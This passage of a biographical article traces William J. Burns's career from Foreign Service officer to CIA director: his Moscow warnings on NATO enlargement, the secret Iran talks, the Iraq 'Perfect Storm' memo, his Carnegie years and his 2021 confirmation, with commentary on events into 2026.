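# William J. Burns, from career diplomat to CIA Director

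## Education and diplomatic career, 1978–2014

William J. Burns (born 1956) is an American diplomat who led the Central Intelligence Agency from March 2021 to January 2025. He was the first career diplomat to do so, according to Georgetown University's *Ambassador William J. Burns*. He joined the Foreign Service, whose career diplomats serve presidents of both parties, in 1982. His main posts were ambassador to Jordan, Assistant Secretary of State for Near Eastern Affairs, ambassador to Russia, Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs, and Deputy Secretary of State, the department's second-ranking job. He ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, between leaving the State Department and joining the CIA.

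A diplomat carries out policy by negotiating for his government, and may tell it privately that it is making a mistake, whereas a CIA director informs policy and leaves the choice to others. In *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, a lecture he gave as director at the Ditchley Foundation in England, Burns (2023) described his job as helping policymakers "understand and shape a world transformed". The word "shape" suggests that the two roles were never entirely separate for him.

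### Oxford, Baker and the transition memo

Burns graduated from La Salle University in Philadelphia with a history degree in 1978. According to La Salle University's *President-elect Joe Biden nominates La Salle alumnus to head the CIA* (2021), he was the university's first recipient of the Marshall Scholarship, a British government award that pays for Americans to study in the United Kingdom. He earned a master's degree and a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. The Association of Marshall Scholars' *William J. Burns* lists the book that came out of his doctorate, *Economic Aid and American Policy Toward Egypt, 1955–1981* (1985). The book covers the years between the American offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam and the assassination of Anwar Sadat, during which the United States repeatedly tried to gain influence in Egypt through loans and wheat.

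Within ten years of joining the Foreign Service, Burns was principal deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's in-house strategy office, under Secretary of State James Baker. In a retirement interview that Dorman (2014) edited for *The Foreign Service Journal*, he said that period was as exciting as any he had known in foreign policy. It included the end of the Cold War, German reunification, the first Gulf War and the Madrid peace conference.

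At the end of 1992, shortly before Bill Clinton took office, Burns drafted a memo for the incoming administration, *Parting Thoughts, U.S. Foreign Policy in the Years Ahead* (Eagleburger, 1993). Lawrence Eagleburger, the outgoing Secretary of State, sent it under his own name to his successor, Warren Christopher, on January 5, 1993. Its routing block lists "S/P:Burns" (S/P is the planning staff). At Ditchley thirty years later, Burns quoted the memo's warning that a return to authoritarianism in Russia, or "an aggressively hostile China", could revive a global military threat. He left out the end of the sentence, which calls this "not likely in the short term".

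The memo raised this only as a possibility. Some of its other warnings did not come true, such as the one that eight or ten new powers might have missiles with nuclear or biological warheads by the end of the decade. Its warnings about Russia were more perceptive. It listed a return to authoritarian rule there among its three most immediate concerns, and identified Ukraine as the most dangerous, though not the most likely, place for Russia to fight a neighbor. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, found no hint in it of NATO's future beyond the Balkans. That slightly overstates the case, since the memo tentatively suggested updating NATO's founding treaty. But the agenda Burns set out did not yet include enlarging the alliance, an issue that would later occupy him in Moscow.

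He spent the mid-1990s in Moscow as the embassy's political chief under Ambassador Thomas Pickering, whom he has named as a role model. His colleagues in Washington evidently thought highly of him. After a bad-tempered summit in Budapest in December 1994, an internal memo in the National Security Archive collection proposed giving any rethink of Russia policy to one smart person who would not leak, and listed "Bill Burns in Moscow" among three candidates. He was the State Department's Executive Secretary, the official who controls what reaches the Secretary's desk, from January 1996 to February 1998, according to the U.S. Department of State's *William Joseph Burns*.

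### Jordan and Libya

Burns presented his credentials as ambassador in Amman in August 1998. King Hussein, who had ruled for more than four decades, died six months later, only weeks after replacing his brother with his son Abdullah as heir. Burns had to show that American support was for Jordan and not just for Hussein, and to persuade Washington of the same thing. "If we didn't have such a partner, we'd have to invent one," he wrote in a cable reproduced in *Back Channel*, the Carnegie Endowment's online archive of his declassified papers. The succession held, and in October 2000 Jordan became the first Arab country to sign a free trade agreement with the United States.

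As Assistant Secretary from June 2001 to March 2005, Burns was responsible for the Middle East and North Africa. The United States invaded Iraq during this period, a war he had warned about in a 2002 memo. The success of those years was with Libya, whose leader, Muammar Qaddafi, wanted to escape the sanctions imposed after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people. Burns handled the American side of the talks on the bombing, together with British officials. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion. The CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had begun separate talks with Libya about its weapons that spring. In October the American and British governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and on December 19 Libya announced that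 it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

The Cipher Brief's *The Discreet Work of CIA Director Bill Burns* dates this persuasion to 2004, but by then Libya had made its decision, and the remaining work was to dismantle equipment and restore relations. At Ditchley, Burns gave no date but recalled meetings with Qaddafi "in the middle of the night in the middle of the desert", and he credited diplomats and intelligence officers jointly. He also called the nuclear program Libya gave up "rudimentary", a fair description because the country was nowhere near building a bomb.

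### Moscow and the warning about Ukraine

Burns returned to Moscow as ambassador in August 2005, taking charge of the embassy on August 18, according to the Baker Institute. Some biographies date his tenure from November, when he presented his credentials. He found Russia richer and angrier than when he had left, and its president, Vladimir Putin, meant to reverse the losses of the 1990s.

Early in 2008, Ukraine and Georgia asked NATO for a Membership Action Plan (MAP), a program of reforms and yearly reviews that prepares a country for membership without guaranteeing it. The Bush administration wanted the alliance to grant both requests at its April summit in Bucharest. Burns argued against this in two documents, which later writers often treat as one and call "the Burns memo".

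The first was an embassy cable of February 1, classified confidential, whose subject line gives WikiLeaks' *Nyet Means Nyet* (2008) its title. It mostly relays the objections of Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov and other officials, and calls enlargement an "emotional and neuralgic" issue for Russia. In its most quoted passage, reprinted in Pearls and Irritations' *Nyet means Nyet*, unnamed experts say Russia worried that a quarrel over NATO could split Ukraine and lead to violence or civil war, in which case Russia would have to decide whether to intervene. The embassy does not make this forecast itself.

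Burns also gave his own view in a private email to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, headed "Russia Strategy". He wrote that Ukrainian entry into NATO was "the brightest of all redlines for the Russian elite (not just Putin)". In two and a half years of conversations with Kremlin hard-liners and Putin's liberal critics, he had met nobody who saw it as anything but a direct challenge to Russian interests. Russia Matters' *William Burns on the ‘Narrow Band of Possibilities’ in US-Russia Relations* (2019) summarizes his predictions that a Membership Action Plan (MAP) for Ukraine might bring Russian meddling in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and that a MAP for Georgia would make a Russian-Georgian war much more likely.

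Burns also advised Rice on how to handle three "potential trainwrecks" that Washington faced with Moscow at once: Kosovo's independence, American missile defenses in Europe, and the two MAPs. In the text later printed in his memoir, he argued that the relationship could survive only one of them. He recommended going ahead on Kosovo, putting off the MAPs until the ground was better prepared, and trying to reach a missile defense deal with Putin before he left the presidency that May. He did not propose giving Russia a permanent veto.

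At the Bucharest summit, NATO followed neither Burns's advice nor the administration's. Germany and France blocked the Membership Action Plans (MAPs), and as compensation the final communiqué stated that Ukraine and Georgia "will become members of NATO", without giving a date or process. Two days later Burns attended a meeting between Bush and Putin in Sochi; the National Security Archive's *Meeting with President of Russia* (2008) lists him as a participant. In a passage quoted by Racket News, Putin told Bush that Ukrainian accession would create "a field of conflict for you and us" for the long term. Burns's embassy titled its report *Russia "Loses" Bucharest* (U.S. Embassy Moscow, 2008). The quotation marks were apt, because Russia had stopped the MAPs and also gained a grievance. Russia fought Georgia that August, seized Crimea in 2014, and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

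People who blame NATO for the war have since cited the cable as their best evidence. In May 2014, *Secret Cable Reveals Russia Warned US in 2008*, from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, recast it as a warning by Lavrov that Western meddling could split Ukraine. Nine days into the 2022 invasion, the Libertarian Institute's *CONFIDENTIAL* (2022) presented it as proof that Washington knew NATO enlargement would cause a war. Common Dreams, on the American left, has also used the email to Rice to blame NATO. Wright (2023), in *The memo that failed to prevent war*, argues more carefully that the Bush administration had a good account of the Russian view and paid it too little attention.

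The documents support Wright's complaint, but they support the stronger claim less well. In his closing comment in the cable, which *NATO Membership for Ukraine Was Always Russia's Red Line* (2025) quotes in full while arguing against enlargement, Burns adds that painting NATO as an enemy was popular in Russia and useful for rallying nationalists. No Western concession would have removed that motive. Events also departed from the prediction. Ukraine never got a MAP, and in 2010 it adopted a law against joining any military bloc. The crisis that ended with the seizure of Crimea began in 2013 over a trade and association agreement with the European Union.

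Defenders of enlargement draw the opposite lesson from Bucharest. They point out that Russia has attacked two countries that NATO left outside and none that it admitted. In April 2022, after Russian troops had killed civilians in Bucha, Volodymyr Zelensky invited Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders who had blocked the MAPs, to come and see what fourteen years of concessions had produced. Burns has moved somewhat toward this camp, at least in emphasis. At Ditchley, nearly two years after Biden sent him to Moscow to warn against an invasion, he attributed the war to Putin's "fixation on controlling Ukraine and its choices". In 2008 he had stressed that the objection was not just Putin's. An account of his view needs both statements, and they are compatible, since a whole elite may resent something that only one man would start a full-scale war over.

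### The Iran back channel

Burns left Moscow on May 12, 2008 and became Under Secretary for Political Affairs the next day. On June 6 he received the rank of Career Ambassador, the highest in the Foreign Service and comparable to a four-star general. Two weeks into the new job he sent Rice a memo on Iran strategy in which, according to Russia Matters, he wrote that Russian help could be instrumental to parts of the strategy.

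The United States had refused to join European governments, Russia and China in nuclear talks with Iran unless Iran first stopped enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for power reactors, which need 3 to 5 percent, and for a bomb, which needs around 90. In July 2008 Bush sent Burns to Geneva to sit in on a session with Iran's negotiator, Saeed Jalili. Burns's instructions were mainly to listen. The State Department had announced the contact days before, though some biographies call it secret.

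He met Jalili again in October 2009, this time one to one, during another round of talks in Geneva. Iran agreed in principle to send about 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a research reactor, and then backed out. The Obama administration used this reversal to persuade Russia and China to vote for much heavier United Nations sanctions in June 2010.

The United States opened a confidential back channel to Iran through Oman, whose sultan had offered to host talks. Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, held a first exploratory meeting there in July 2012. In March 2013 Burns, by then Deputy Secretary of State, led the delegation with Sullivan. According to Burns's account in the Carnegie archive, Obama's guidance was "Don't screw it up." Burns and Sullivan brought one important concession, which was that the United States would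 consider letting Iran keep a small enrichment program if it accepted tight limits and inspections. Little happened until Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president that June. The secret talks then moved quickly and by November had produced most of a draft agreement, which the Americans brought into the formal talks in Geneva.

Iran and the six powers signed the interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, on November 24, 2013. It froze the program for six months, renewably, while they negotiated a final deal:

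- Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent. It diluted or converted to oxide its stock of roughly 200 kilograms at near 20 percent, the most worrying material, because reaching 20 percent takes most of the work of reaching 90.
- It installed no more centrifuges. It had about 19,000, of which around 10,000 were running, and the idle ones stayed idle.
- It halted major work on the Arak reactor, which could have given it plutonium, the other route to a bomb.
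- International inspectors got daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.
- In return Iran received relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue, in installments. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed, and so did the freeze on most of its roughly $100 billion in reserves abroad.

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the nuclear agreement with Iran a historic mistake, mainly because it accepted enrichment on Iranian soil, which the Security Council had repeatedly ordered Iran to suspend. Burns answered in *The New York Times* in April 2015 that in a perfect world Iran would have no enrichment, but that nobody could wish or bomb away what its engineers already knew. He argued that the realistic aim was to limit the program for a long time and watch it closely. The dispute depends mainly on whether sanctions or force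 could have ended Iranian enrichment. If so, Burns and Sullivan gave away the main point before the formal talks began. If not, holding out for zero only meant more centrifuges each year, as it had when the United States refused to talk.

Critics also disliked the secrecy. Israel and the Gulf monarchies learned late that their protector, the United States, had been negotiating with their enemy, Iran. France, a party to the formal talks, publicly objected to an early draft. Burns has described the secrecy as an achievement, telling *The Foreign Service Journal* that it was "not easy to do in this day and age". It probably made the draft possible, since neither government could have defended the first meetings at home, but it also gave the allies a reason to distrust the result.

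A third complaint, which intensified with the final deal, was that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and the militias it armed. Burns argued then, and has argued since, for addressing the gravest threat first while also working on the others.

Burns had meant to leave earlier, but Secretary of State John Kerry and then Obama asked him to stay. *Exit Interview From State* (Rothkopf, 2014) gives his retirement date as October 24, 2014, while State Department records show his appointment ending on November 3. He was only the second career diplomat to become deputy secretary of state. Kerry called him "the gold standard for quiet, head-down, get-it-done diplomacy".

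### What became of the deal

The final agreement, reached in July 2015, capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent for fifteen years, and cut the centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 for ten. Inspectors repeatedly certified that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew, calling the deal too weak and too short, and restored the sanctions. Iran began breaking the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far beyond anything it held in 2013.

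The Biden administration, in which Burns ran the CIA, tried and failed to revive the deal. Its Iran envoy, Robert Malley, has since written that Biden helped create the conditions for war. Reason's *A Pointless War* (2026) quotes him and blames hawks in both parties for closing off compromise. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They attacked again, on a far larger scale, on the last weekend of February 2026, between two scheduled rounds of talks. Foreign Affairs' *America's War of Choice on Iran* (2026) recounts that they struck hundreds of sites and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated across the region and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

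Burns criticized the war twice that April. AP's *Former CIA director calls conflict with Iran ‘war of choice’* (2026) reported his remarks on a *Foreign Affairs* podcast, where he rejected Trump's claim to have changed the regime. He said the regime was weaker but "even nastier and more radical". He had long thought it was heading for collapse and feared that the war had slowed this down. He also worried that Washington might declare victory and leave Europeans and Gulf Arabs to reopen the strait.

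On April 7, Trump accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had brokered, ninety minutes before his own deadline for destroying Iran's "whole civilisation", according to Dawn's *Peace was within reach. Then came the missiles*. Later that month, Burns made a fuller case in *The New York Times*. According to the summary in Fakti's *Former CIA Director William Burns* (2026), he drew three lessons: hard problems take patience, force rarely works without diplomacy and intelligence that leaders take seriously, and hitting immediate threats without a long-term plan creates larger ones. His strongest evidence was the Strait of Hormuz. He argued that control of the strait now gave Tehran more leverage than its nuclear program, missiles or allied militias ever had. In his view, Bush and Obama had both considered a war and judged the risks too high, but Trump, encouraged by the 2025 strikes and the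 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had made a tragic choice. Burns still saw a small chance for a negotiated settlement if the administration could set priorities and give up on quick fixes.

Burns is not a neutral judge, because he negotiated the policy that the war replaced. That same month, Mead objected in *It's Way Too Early to Declare Defeat in Iran* to the hardening consensus that the war was a disaster. A few weeks of fighting could not prove or disprove Burns's claim about the regime's lifespan. His position on the nuclear question is stronger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, which does not defend the old approach, predicts that Iran's leaders will still want a bomb and will pursue it in many small, easily hidden plants instead of a few large ones under mountains. The 2013 agreement relied on daily inspections of known buildings,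 which are much harder to apply to a program built this way.

In 2008, William Burns succeeded R. Nicholas Burns, who is no relation, as Under Secretary. Nicholas Burns is the Ambassador Burns who appeared on two programs about Iran. On Point's *What does the Iran peace memo mean for the U.S.?* discussed the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026. NPR's *Former U.S. envoy reacts to Iran strikes and NATO summit* (Fink, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026) covered the strikes that were in the news again by July 9.

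## The Carnegie presidency and The Back Channel, 2015–2021

Burns became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in February 2015, about three months after he left the State Department. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the endowment in 1910 with $10 million to abolish war. It is the oldest international affairs think tank in the United States, according to ChinaFile's page for *A World in Transition* (2018), a podcast that Burns recorded with his Carnegie colleague Paul Haenle. Its scholars, many of them former officials, publish under their own names, and the institution takes no policy positions.

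Carnegie already had centers in Moscow, Beijing, Beirut and Brussels, and in April 2016 Burns opened another in New Delhi. The network gave Carnegie local researchers in countries that U.S. officials found hard to understand, but it also left Carnegie vulnerable to those countries' governments. Carnegie ran the Beijing center with Tsinghua University, a tie that senators questioned when Biden nominated Burns to lead the CIA. The Russian government shut the Moscow center in April 2022.

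The Carnegie project that most influenced policy in those years examined how trade, defense spending and other foreign policies affected Americans' livelihoods. Its researchers interviewed people in Ohio, Colorado and Nebraska and published their conclusions in a September 2020 report. Jake Sullivan, Burns's partner in the secret Iran talks, co-wrote it. As Biden's national security adviser, he made "a foreign policy for the middle class" an official slogan.

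### Technology

Carnegie also did more work on technology under Burns. In March 2017 its cyber researchers proposed that governments promise not to tamper with financial data. In September 2019 Steven Feldstein, a Carnegie fellow, published an index of surveillance that uses artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition. He found such surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he studied. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32.

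Burns's longest treatment of the subject was *The Rules of the Brave New Cyberworld* (2017), an essay he wrote with Jared Cohen, the head of Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company. Burns and Cohen asked how four old tools of statecraft (power, coercion, alliances and foreign aid) would work online. They saw several obstacles to coercion there. Deterrence requires a credible threat against a known opponent, but a government may get no warning of a cyberattack, may not know who launched it, and has no accepted scale of proportionate response. They wanted states with cyber weapons to set up crisis channels, as the nuclear powers had, and to agree that stealing commercial secrets was illegal even if ordinary spying was not. They also wanted Washington to make aid for fiber-optic cables depend on how the receiving country governed its internet.

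Burns and Cohen modeled these rules on the nuclear order, but they also gave a good reason to doubt the comparison. Cyber weapons don't require rare materials or huge investment, so small groups can acquire them, and there is no equivalent of a centrifuge hall for inspectors to visit. Stewart Baker, Burns and colleagues continued the discussion that April in *Brave New Cyberworld* (2017), at an event hosted by Carnegie and Jigsaw.

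The 2017 essay does not mention AI. In the 2018 podcast, Burns listed new technologies among the forces changing the world, along with the rise of China and India and disorder in the Middle East. In *The Diplomacy Imperative*, an interview with *The Foreign Service Journal*, Burns (2019) warned that advances in AI and synthetic biology could outpace efforts to agree on international rules for them. In *The Lost Art of American Diplomacy*, Burns (2019) wanted the State Department to lead in writing those rules and to teach the subject to every new officer. He admitted that in his last years in government he and his colleagues had been "collectively faking it" in meetings on cyberwarfare and data. He did not say what rules on AI should contain, and his concern before 2021 was mainly that diplomats did not know enough to negotiate them.

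### The case for diplomacy

*The Lost Art of American Diplomacy* is partly an extract from Burns's memoir, *The Back Channel*, which Random House published in March 2019. The book, about 500 pages long, follows his career in order and ends with a chapter of proposals. Burns argues that the United States let its diplomacy wither after the Cold War because the country seemed strong enough to need little of it. James Baker opened a dozen embassies in the former Soviet Union without asking Congress for more money. The foreign affairs budget shrank by nearly half between 1985 and 2000, and the Foreign Service stopped taking recruits for a time in the 1990s. After September 11, 2001, presidents turned to the military first and assigned diplomats to rebuild Afghanistan and Iraq, a job Burns thinks no foreign power could have done.

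Burns blamed Donald Trump for making this much worse, but not for starting it. In *How to Save the Power of Diplomacy*, Burns (2019) wrote in the *New York Times* that Trump's departure would not be enough to fix it. The White House had tried to cut the State Department's funding by a third, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson had reduced recruitment by more than half. Wilkins (2019), in *A Diplomat's Last Mission*, notes that the week *The Back Channel* came out, the administration proposed another cut of 22 percent, or $12.5 billion, and an increase of $33 billion for defense. Congress refused most of these cuts.

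His remedies are mostly practical. He would enlarge the Foreign Service slightly, so that officers could leave their desks for training as soldiers do, and have them study past negotiations, including failed ones. He would hire technologists in mid-career, for short stints if necessary. He would also remove layers of approval. As deputy secretary, he once received a half-page memo on a minor matter with a page and a half of clearances attached. His largest and vaguest proposal is a "domestic compact" in which leaders show Americans what they gain from involvement abroad. The Carnegie study of the middle class was an attempt to work out the details of that proposal.

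Better training and fewer clearances would improve the State Department but would not make a president listen to it, as the most famous document Burns released with the book illustrates.

### "The Perfect Storm"

Burns (2019) published nearly 100 declassified cables, memos and emails in *The Back Channel*, the online archive that accompanies his memoir. One was a memo to Secretary of State Colin Powell about the coming war in Iraq. Strobel (2019), in *Long-Classified Memo Surfaces Warning of 'Perfect Storm' From Invading Iraq*, dates it to July 29, 2002. Journalists had known of the memo since 2003 but had not seen the text.

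David Pearce, who ran the State Department's Iraq and Iran office, wrote the first draft of Burns's *Iraq: The Perfect Storm*. Burns and his deputy Ryan Crocker then joined him for what Burns calls the most depressing brainstorming session of their careers, and Pearce revised the draft. The released copy runs to ten pages and describes what might go wrong before, during and after an invasion. Its main forecasts compare with events as follows.

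| Forecast in July 2002 | What happened |
|---|---|
| France, Russia and China attack the "rush to war" at the United Nations | They did, in early 2003 |
| Israel bombs western Iraq, and Hezbollah attacks Israel from Lebanon | Neither joined the war |
| Saddam Hussein fires a chemical missile that causes hundreds of casualties in Tel Aviv | He had no such weapons ready to use |
| Turkey seizes Mosul, then occupies the whole Kurdish north | Turkey did not invade |
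| Oil fires burn for three months | A few wells burned, for weeks |
| Iraqis take revenge on officials of Saddam's Baath Party, mostly at night | Revenge killings began soon after Baghdad fell |
| Armed groups attack American patrols in Baghdad, the Shia south and the Sunni towns | Attackers had killed about 3,500 American troops by 2011 |
| Sunni and Shia leaders unite to push out the exiles whom Washington installed | Sunnis and Shia fought a civil war |
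| Building a democracy is "a five- or ten-year job" | Combat troops stayed more than eight years |

The forecasts for the invasion itself were mostly wrong, but those for the occupation were much more accurate. Some details were strikingly close to what happened. The three diplomats imagined a popular Shia leader emerging from Saddam City, a Baghdad slum, to challenge the new government. Muqtada al-Sadr did so, though he was a cleric and not the army colonel they had imagined, and his followers renamed the slum Sadr City. The diplomats also guessed that Osama bin Laden would turn up alive in northwest Pakistan, where American commandos found him nine years later.

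They compared two plans for the aftermath. Under the first, the United States would install exiles and leave quickly. In their scenario, resentment of the exiles would grow until a new council asked the last American troops to go. Under the second, an American official would run Iraq until elections, and most bureaucrats would keep their jobs. The United States would then be responsible for Iraq's security for years. The Bush administration chose something like the second plan in May 2003, but it dissolved the Iraqi army and barred tens of thousands of Baath members from government work.

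Task & Purpose, a military news site, calls the memo "prescient on many levels". That is fair to its account of the occupation, but the memo listed dozens of possible disasters without saying how likely any of them was, so some were bound to happen. Burns is more modest in *How We Tried to Slow the Rush to War in Iraq* (2019), calling the memo a hurried list of "horribles" that exaggerated the chemical danger and understated how quickly Sunni-Shia killing would spread. He also says it highlighted Iraq's sectarian divisions. It did mention them, but the coalition in its main scenario gives the opposite impression. He writes that none of its authors seriously considered that Saddam might have no banned weapons left.

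Two weeks later the CIA completed its own paper, also called "The Perfect Storm", which warned of anarchy, the breakup of Iraq and a surge in terrorism, according to In These Times, citing a *Washington Post* report. The shared title makes the two papers easy to confuse. Together they make it hard to blame the war on a lack of expert advice.

The diplomats did not oppose the war. They opened their memo by writing that "we all seek" regime change, and added that if done right it could be a "tremendous boon" to the region. Burns has since explained that they held back because they expected nobody beyond Powell to listen to a flat objection. In August 2002 he told Powell that they had lost the argument over regime change and were now choosing between "a smart way and a dumb way" of doing it. He calls the failure to take a hard stand, or to argue for containing Saddam instead, his "biggest professional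 regret".

Burns gives several reasons for not resigning: loyalty to Powell and his colleagues, Foreign Service discipline, the belief that he could prevent worse mistakes from inside, attachment to his twenty-year career, and a feeling that Saddam deserved to go. He finds his own answer "garbled and unsatisfying". Three less senior diplomats did resign in early 2003, and the war went ahead. Burns was responsible for the whole Middle East, so his resignation would have attracted more attention, but it very probably would not have stopped Bush.

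### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers admired the book, and several had backgrounds in diplomacy, like Burns. Beecroft (2019), in *The Foreign Service Journal*, called it a "powerful and timely" piece of advocacy. Grappo, a former ambassador, predicted in a review for The Cipher Brief that it would outlast most officials' memoirs. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review.

Reviewers who complained about the memoir mostly found Burns too reticent. He covers his life before college in three paragraphs, and RealClearBooks' *William Burns's Decades of Diplomacy* (2019), which considers the book essential, concludes that he has put his inner life off limits. The New York Journal of Books review *The Back Channel*, in a passage reprinted by Book Marks, objects that he does not describe how anyone in the White House Situation Room reacted during the raid that killed bin Laden, although he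 was there.

Perry Cammack, a former Carnegie fellow, made a more serious version of this criticism in *A Man for All Ages*, published in The Cairo Review. He thought the Iraq memo was brilliant and Burns's reflections on it were required reading for public servants. But he suspected that Burns's courtesy toward the people he had worked for kept readers from learning how, step by step, American policy got into such a state. In his *Financial Times* review, *The fallen superpower*, Barber (2019) found Burns "refreshingly candid" about the misuse of American power but sometimes too reasonable. He thought Burns glossed over King Hussein's refusal to join the coalition against Iraq in 1990, gave too much credit to an agreement with China on commercial hacking, and was at his weakest defending the Iran deal.

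Two political scientists questioned the argument itself in an online roundtable that December. Bruce Jentleson wanted more concrete policies and thought Burns drew too heavily on the late twentieth century. James Lebovic doubted that different American choices would have produced much better results in places like Syria. Lebovic's objection is harder to answer, because much of the book assumes that wiser diplomacy was available and would have worked. That is plausible for Iraq, where the alternative was not to invade, but for Syria Burns has to argue that some unproven mixture of pressure and restraint would have ended a civil war.

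### From the "weak state" to the 2025 letter

In November 2019 the diplomats Bill Taylor, George Kent and Marie Yovanovitch testified in the inquiry that led to Trump's first impeachment, for pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. Trump's supporters saw them as part of a "deep state" of officials working against an elected president. Burns (2019), in *I Fear the Weak State*, replied that the real danger was a "weak state" whose institutions could no longer restrain corruption at home or compete abroad. He pointed out that officers who had negotiated the Iran deal were now dismantling it on Trump's orders. In his view, career officials must carry out policies they dislike, but also object through official channels and report wrongdoing. He conceded that the State Department had often been passive-aggressive toward new administrations and protective of its own people.

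In July 2020, Burns (2020) rejected both withdrawing from the world and trying to restore the dominance of the 1990s in *The United States Needs a New Foreign Policy*. That September he wrote about the Foreign Service again, this time with Linda Thomas-Greenfield, later Biden's ambassador to the United Nations. The two had joined the service in the same class of 32 in January 1982, she as a Black woman from the segregated South and he as the son of an Army officer. In *The Transformation of Diplomacy*, Burns and Thomas-Greenfield (2020) argued that earlier reforms had failed because they focused on organization charts and neglected people. They proposed, among other things, a reserve corps of former officers whom the State Department could call back.

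The second Trump administration took the opposite approach. In February 2025 Trump issued an order under which diplomats could lose their jobs for failing to carry out his policies faithfully. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued for shrinking the State Department, which he called bloated and unfit for competition between great powers. He said its costs had soared without matching results, and he planned to eliminate more than 130 of its 734 offices and cut staff in the United States by 15 percent. He also complained that left-wing activists had used the human rights bureau to pursue their own causes. On July 11 the department dismissed more than 1,300 people, including 246 Foreign Service officers. Rubio said it was abolishing positions, not targeting individuals.

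Burns responded in *A Letter to America's Discarded Public Servants*, published in *The Atlantic* on August 20, 2025. He agreed that the department needed reform but said there was "a smart way and a dumb way" to do it, a phrase he had used with Powell about Iraq. As ambassador in Moscow, he had cut staff by about 15 percent over three years. Now one diplomat had been given six hours to clear his office, and remarked that Putin had given him six days when Russia expelled him. Burns called the process retribution, meant to frighten those who remained into silence. Landay, who reported on the letter for Reuters, got no immediate comment from the White House.

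Burns's main argument was that leaders who punish dissent make worse decisions. He cited Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he had watched closely as CIA director. Putin had relied on the advice of a few men who shared his illusions or had learned not to question them. Burns's own experience in 2002 complicates the argument, since Bush's government allowed and received plenty of dissent but still invaded Iraq.

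Burns and Rubio agreed on more about the layoffs than the tone of the letter suggests. Both thought the department had too many layers and that officials must carry out a president's policies. Burns's strongest objection was to the method. The department chose whom to lay off largely by the job they held on May 29, 2025, although Foreign Service officers change jobs every few years, so an expert on China could be dismissed for working in an unpopular office that spring. This weakens his charge of retribution, because such a rule removes loyal officers along with any disloyal ones. The charge fits the choice of offices better, since Rubio had openly objected to the politics of some of them.

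## CIA Director in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza, 2021–2025

Joe Biden announced on January 11, 2021, that he would nominate Burns to run the CIA. Many people had expected Burns to become Secretary of State, but Biden gave that job to Antony Blinken. The Los Angeles Times' *Biden chooses veteran diplomat William Burns as his CIA director* (2021) attributes the choice largely to the state of the agency. Donald Trump had ridiculed its findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election and replaced career experts with loyalists. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project as *President-elect Biden Announces Ambassador William J. Burns as his Nominee* (2021), Biden praised Burns for believing that "intelligence must be apolitical". Former CIA officers welcomed the choice. Burns had never recruited a spy, but he had read the agency's reports for decades.

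### The hearing

James Baker, for whom Burns had worked thirty years earlier, told the Senate Intelligence Committee on February 24 that confirming him should be a "bipartisan no-brainer". In *Statement for the Record*, Burns (2021) promised that "politics must stop where intelligence work begins". His four priorities were China, technology, people and partnerships. He called China's leadership "adversarial, predatory" and the biggest geopolitical test for the United States, but also wanted to work with it on climate change and nuclear proliferation.

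Senator Angus King asked how Burns would keep that promise, according to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). King worried less about doctored reports than about the ordinary wish to tell the boss what he wants to hear, and he brought up Burns's regret over Iraq. Burns replied that the tone "gets set at the top" and that Biden had asked for candor. He also promised to strengthen the ombudsman to whom analysts can report political pressure, which was the more useful part of his answer because a president's tone can change.

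Burns also made a more specific commitment in writing, Pincus reported in a column for The Cipher Brief. If a senior official publicly contradicted the intelligence, Burns would suggest a correction to that official, unless the correction would expose sources or methods. He would also correct his own public errors.

Senator Marco Rubio pressed Burns on the Carnegie Endowment's Chinese links. Carnegie had taken money from the China-United States Exchange Foundation, part of the Communist Party's foreign influence network. The Washington Examiner's *Biden CIA pick pushes back on concerns about Carnegie Endowment’s China connections* puts the donations at between $100,000 and $249,999. Burns said he had inherited the relationship and ended it soon after he arrived because he shared Rubio's concern. He defended a 2019 trip to China for eleven congressional aides as a chance for them to confront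 Chinese officials directly. He also said he would have closed Carnegie's Beijing center if its scholars had begun to censor themselves.

These answers satisfied the committee but did not account for a board appointment that Burns could not have inherited. The *Examiner* also reports that Zhang Yichen, a Chinese businessman with ties to party-linked organizations, joined Carnegie's board in 2016, under Burns, and that Zhang's firm gave hundreds of thousands of dollars.

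The committee approved Burns unanimously on March 2. Ted Cruz then held up the final vote to get sanctions on Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that would carry Russian gas to Germany without crossing Ukraine. According to CBS News' *William Burns wins Senate confirmation as next CIA director* (2021), Cruz relented after Blinken publicly threatened the companies involved, and the Senate confirmed Burns by a unanimous voice vote on March 18. Two months later the administration waived sanctions on the company that owned the pipeline, which probably made later American threats less credible in Moscow.

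### Why send a spy chief?

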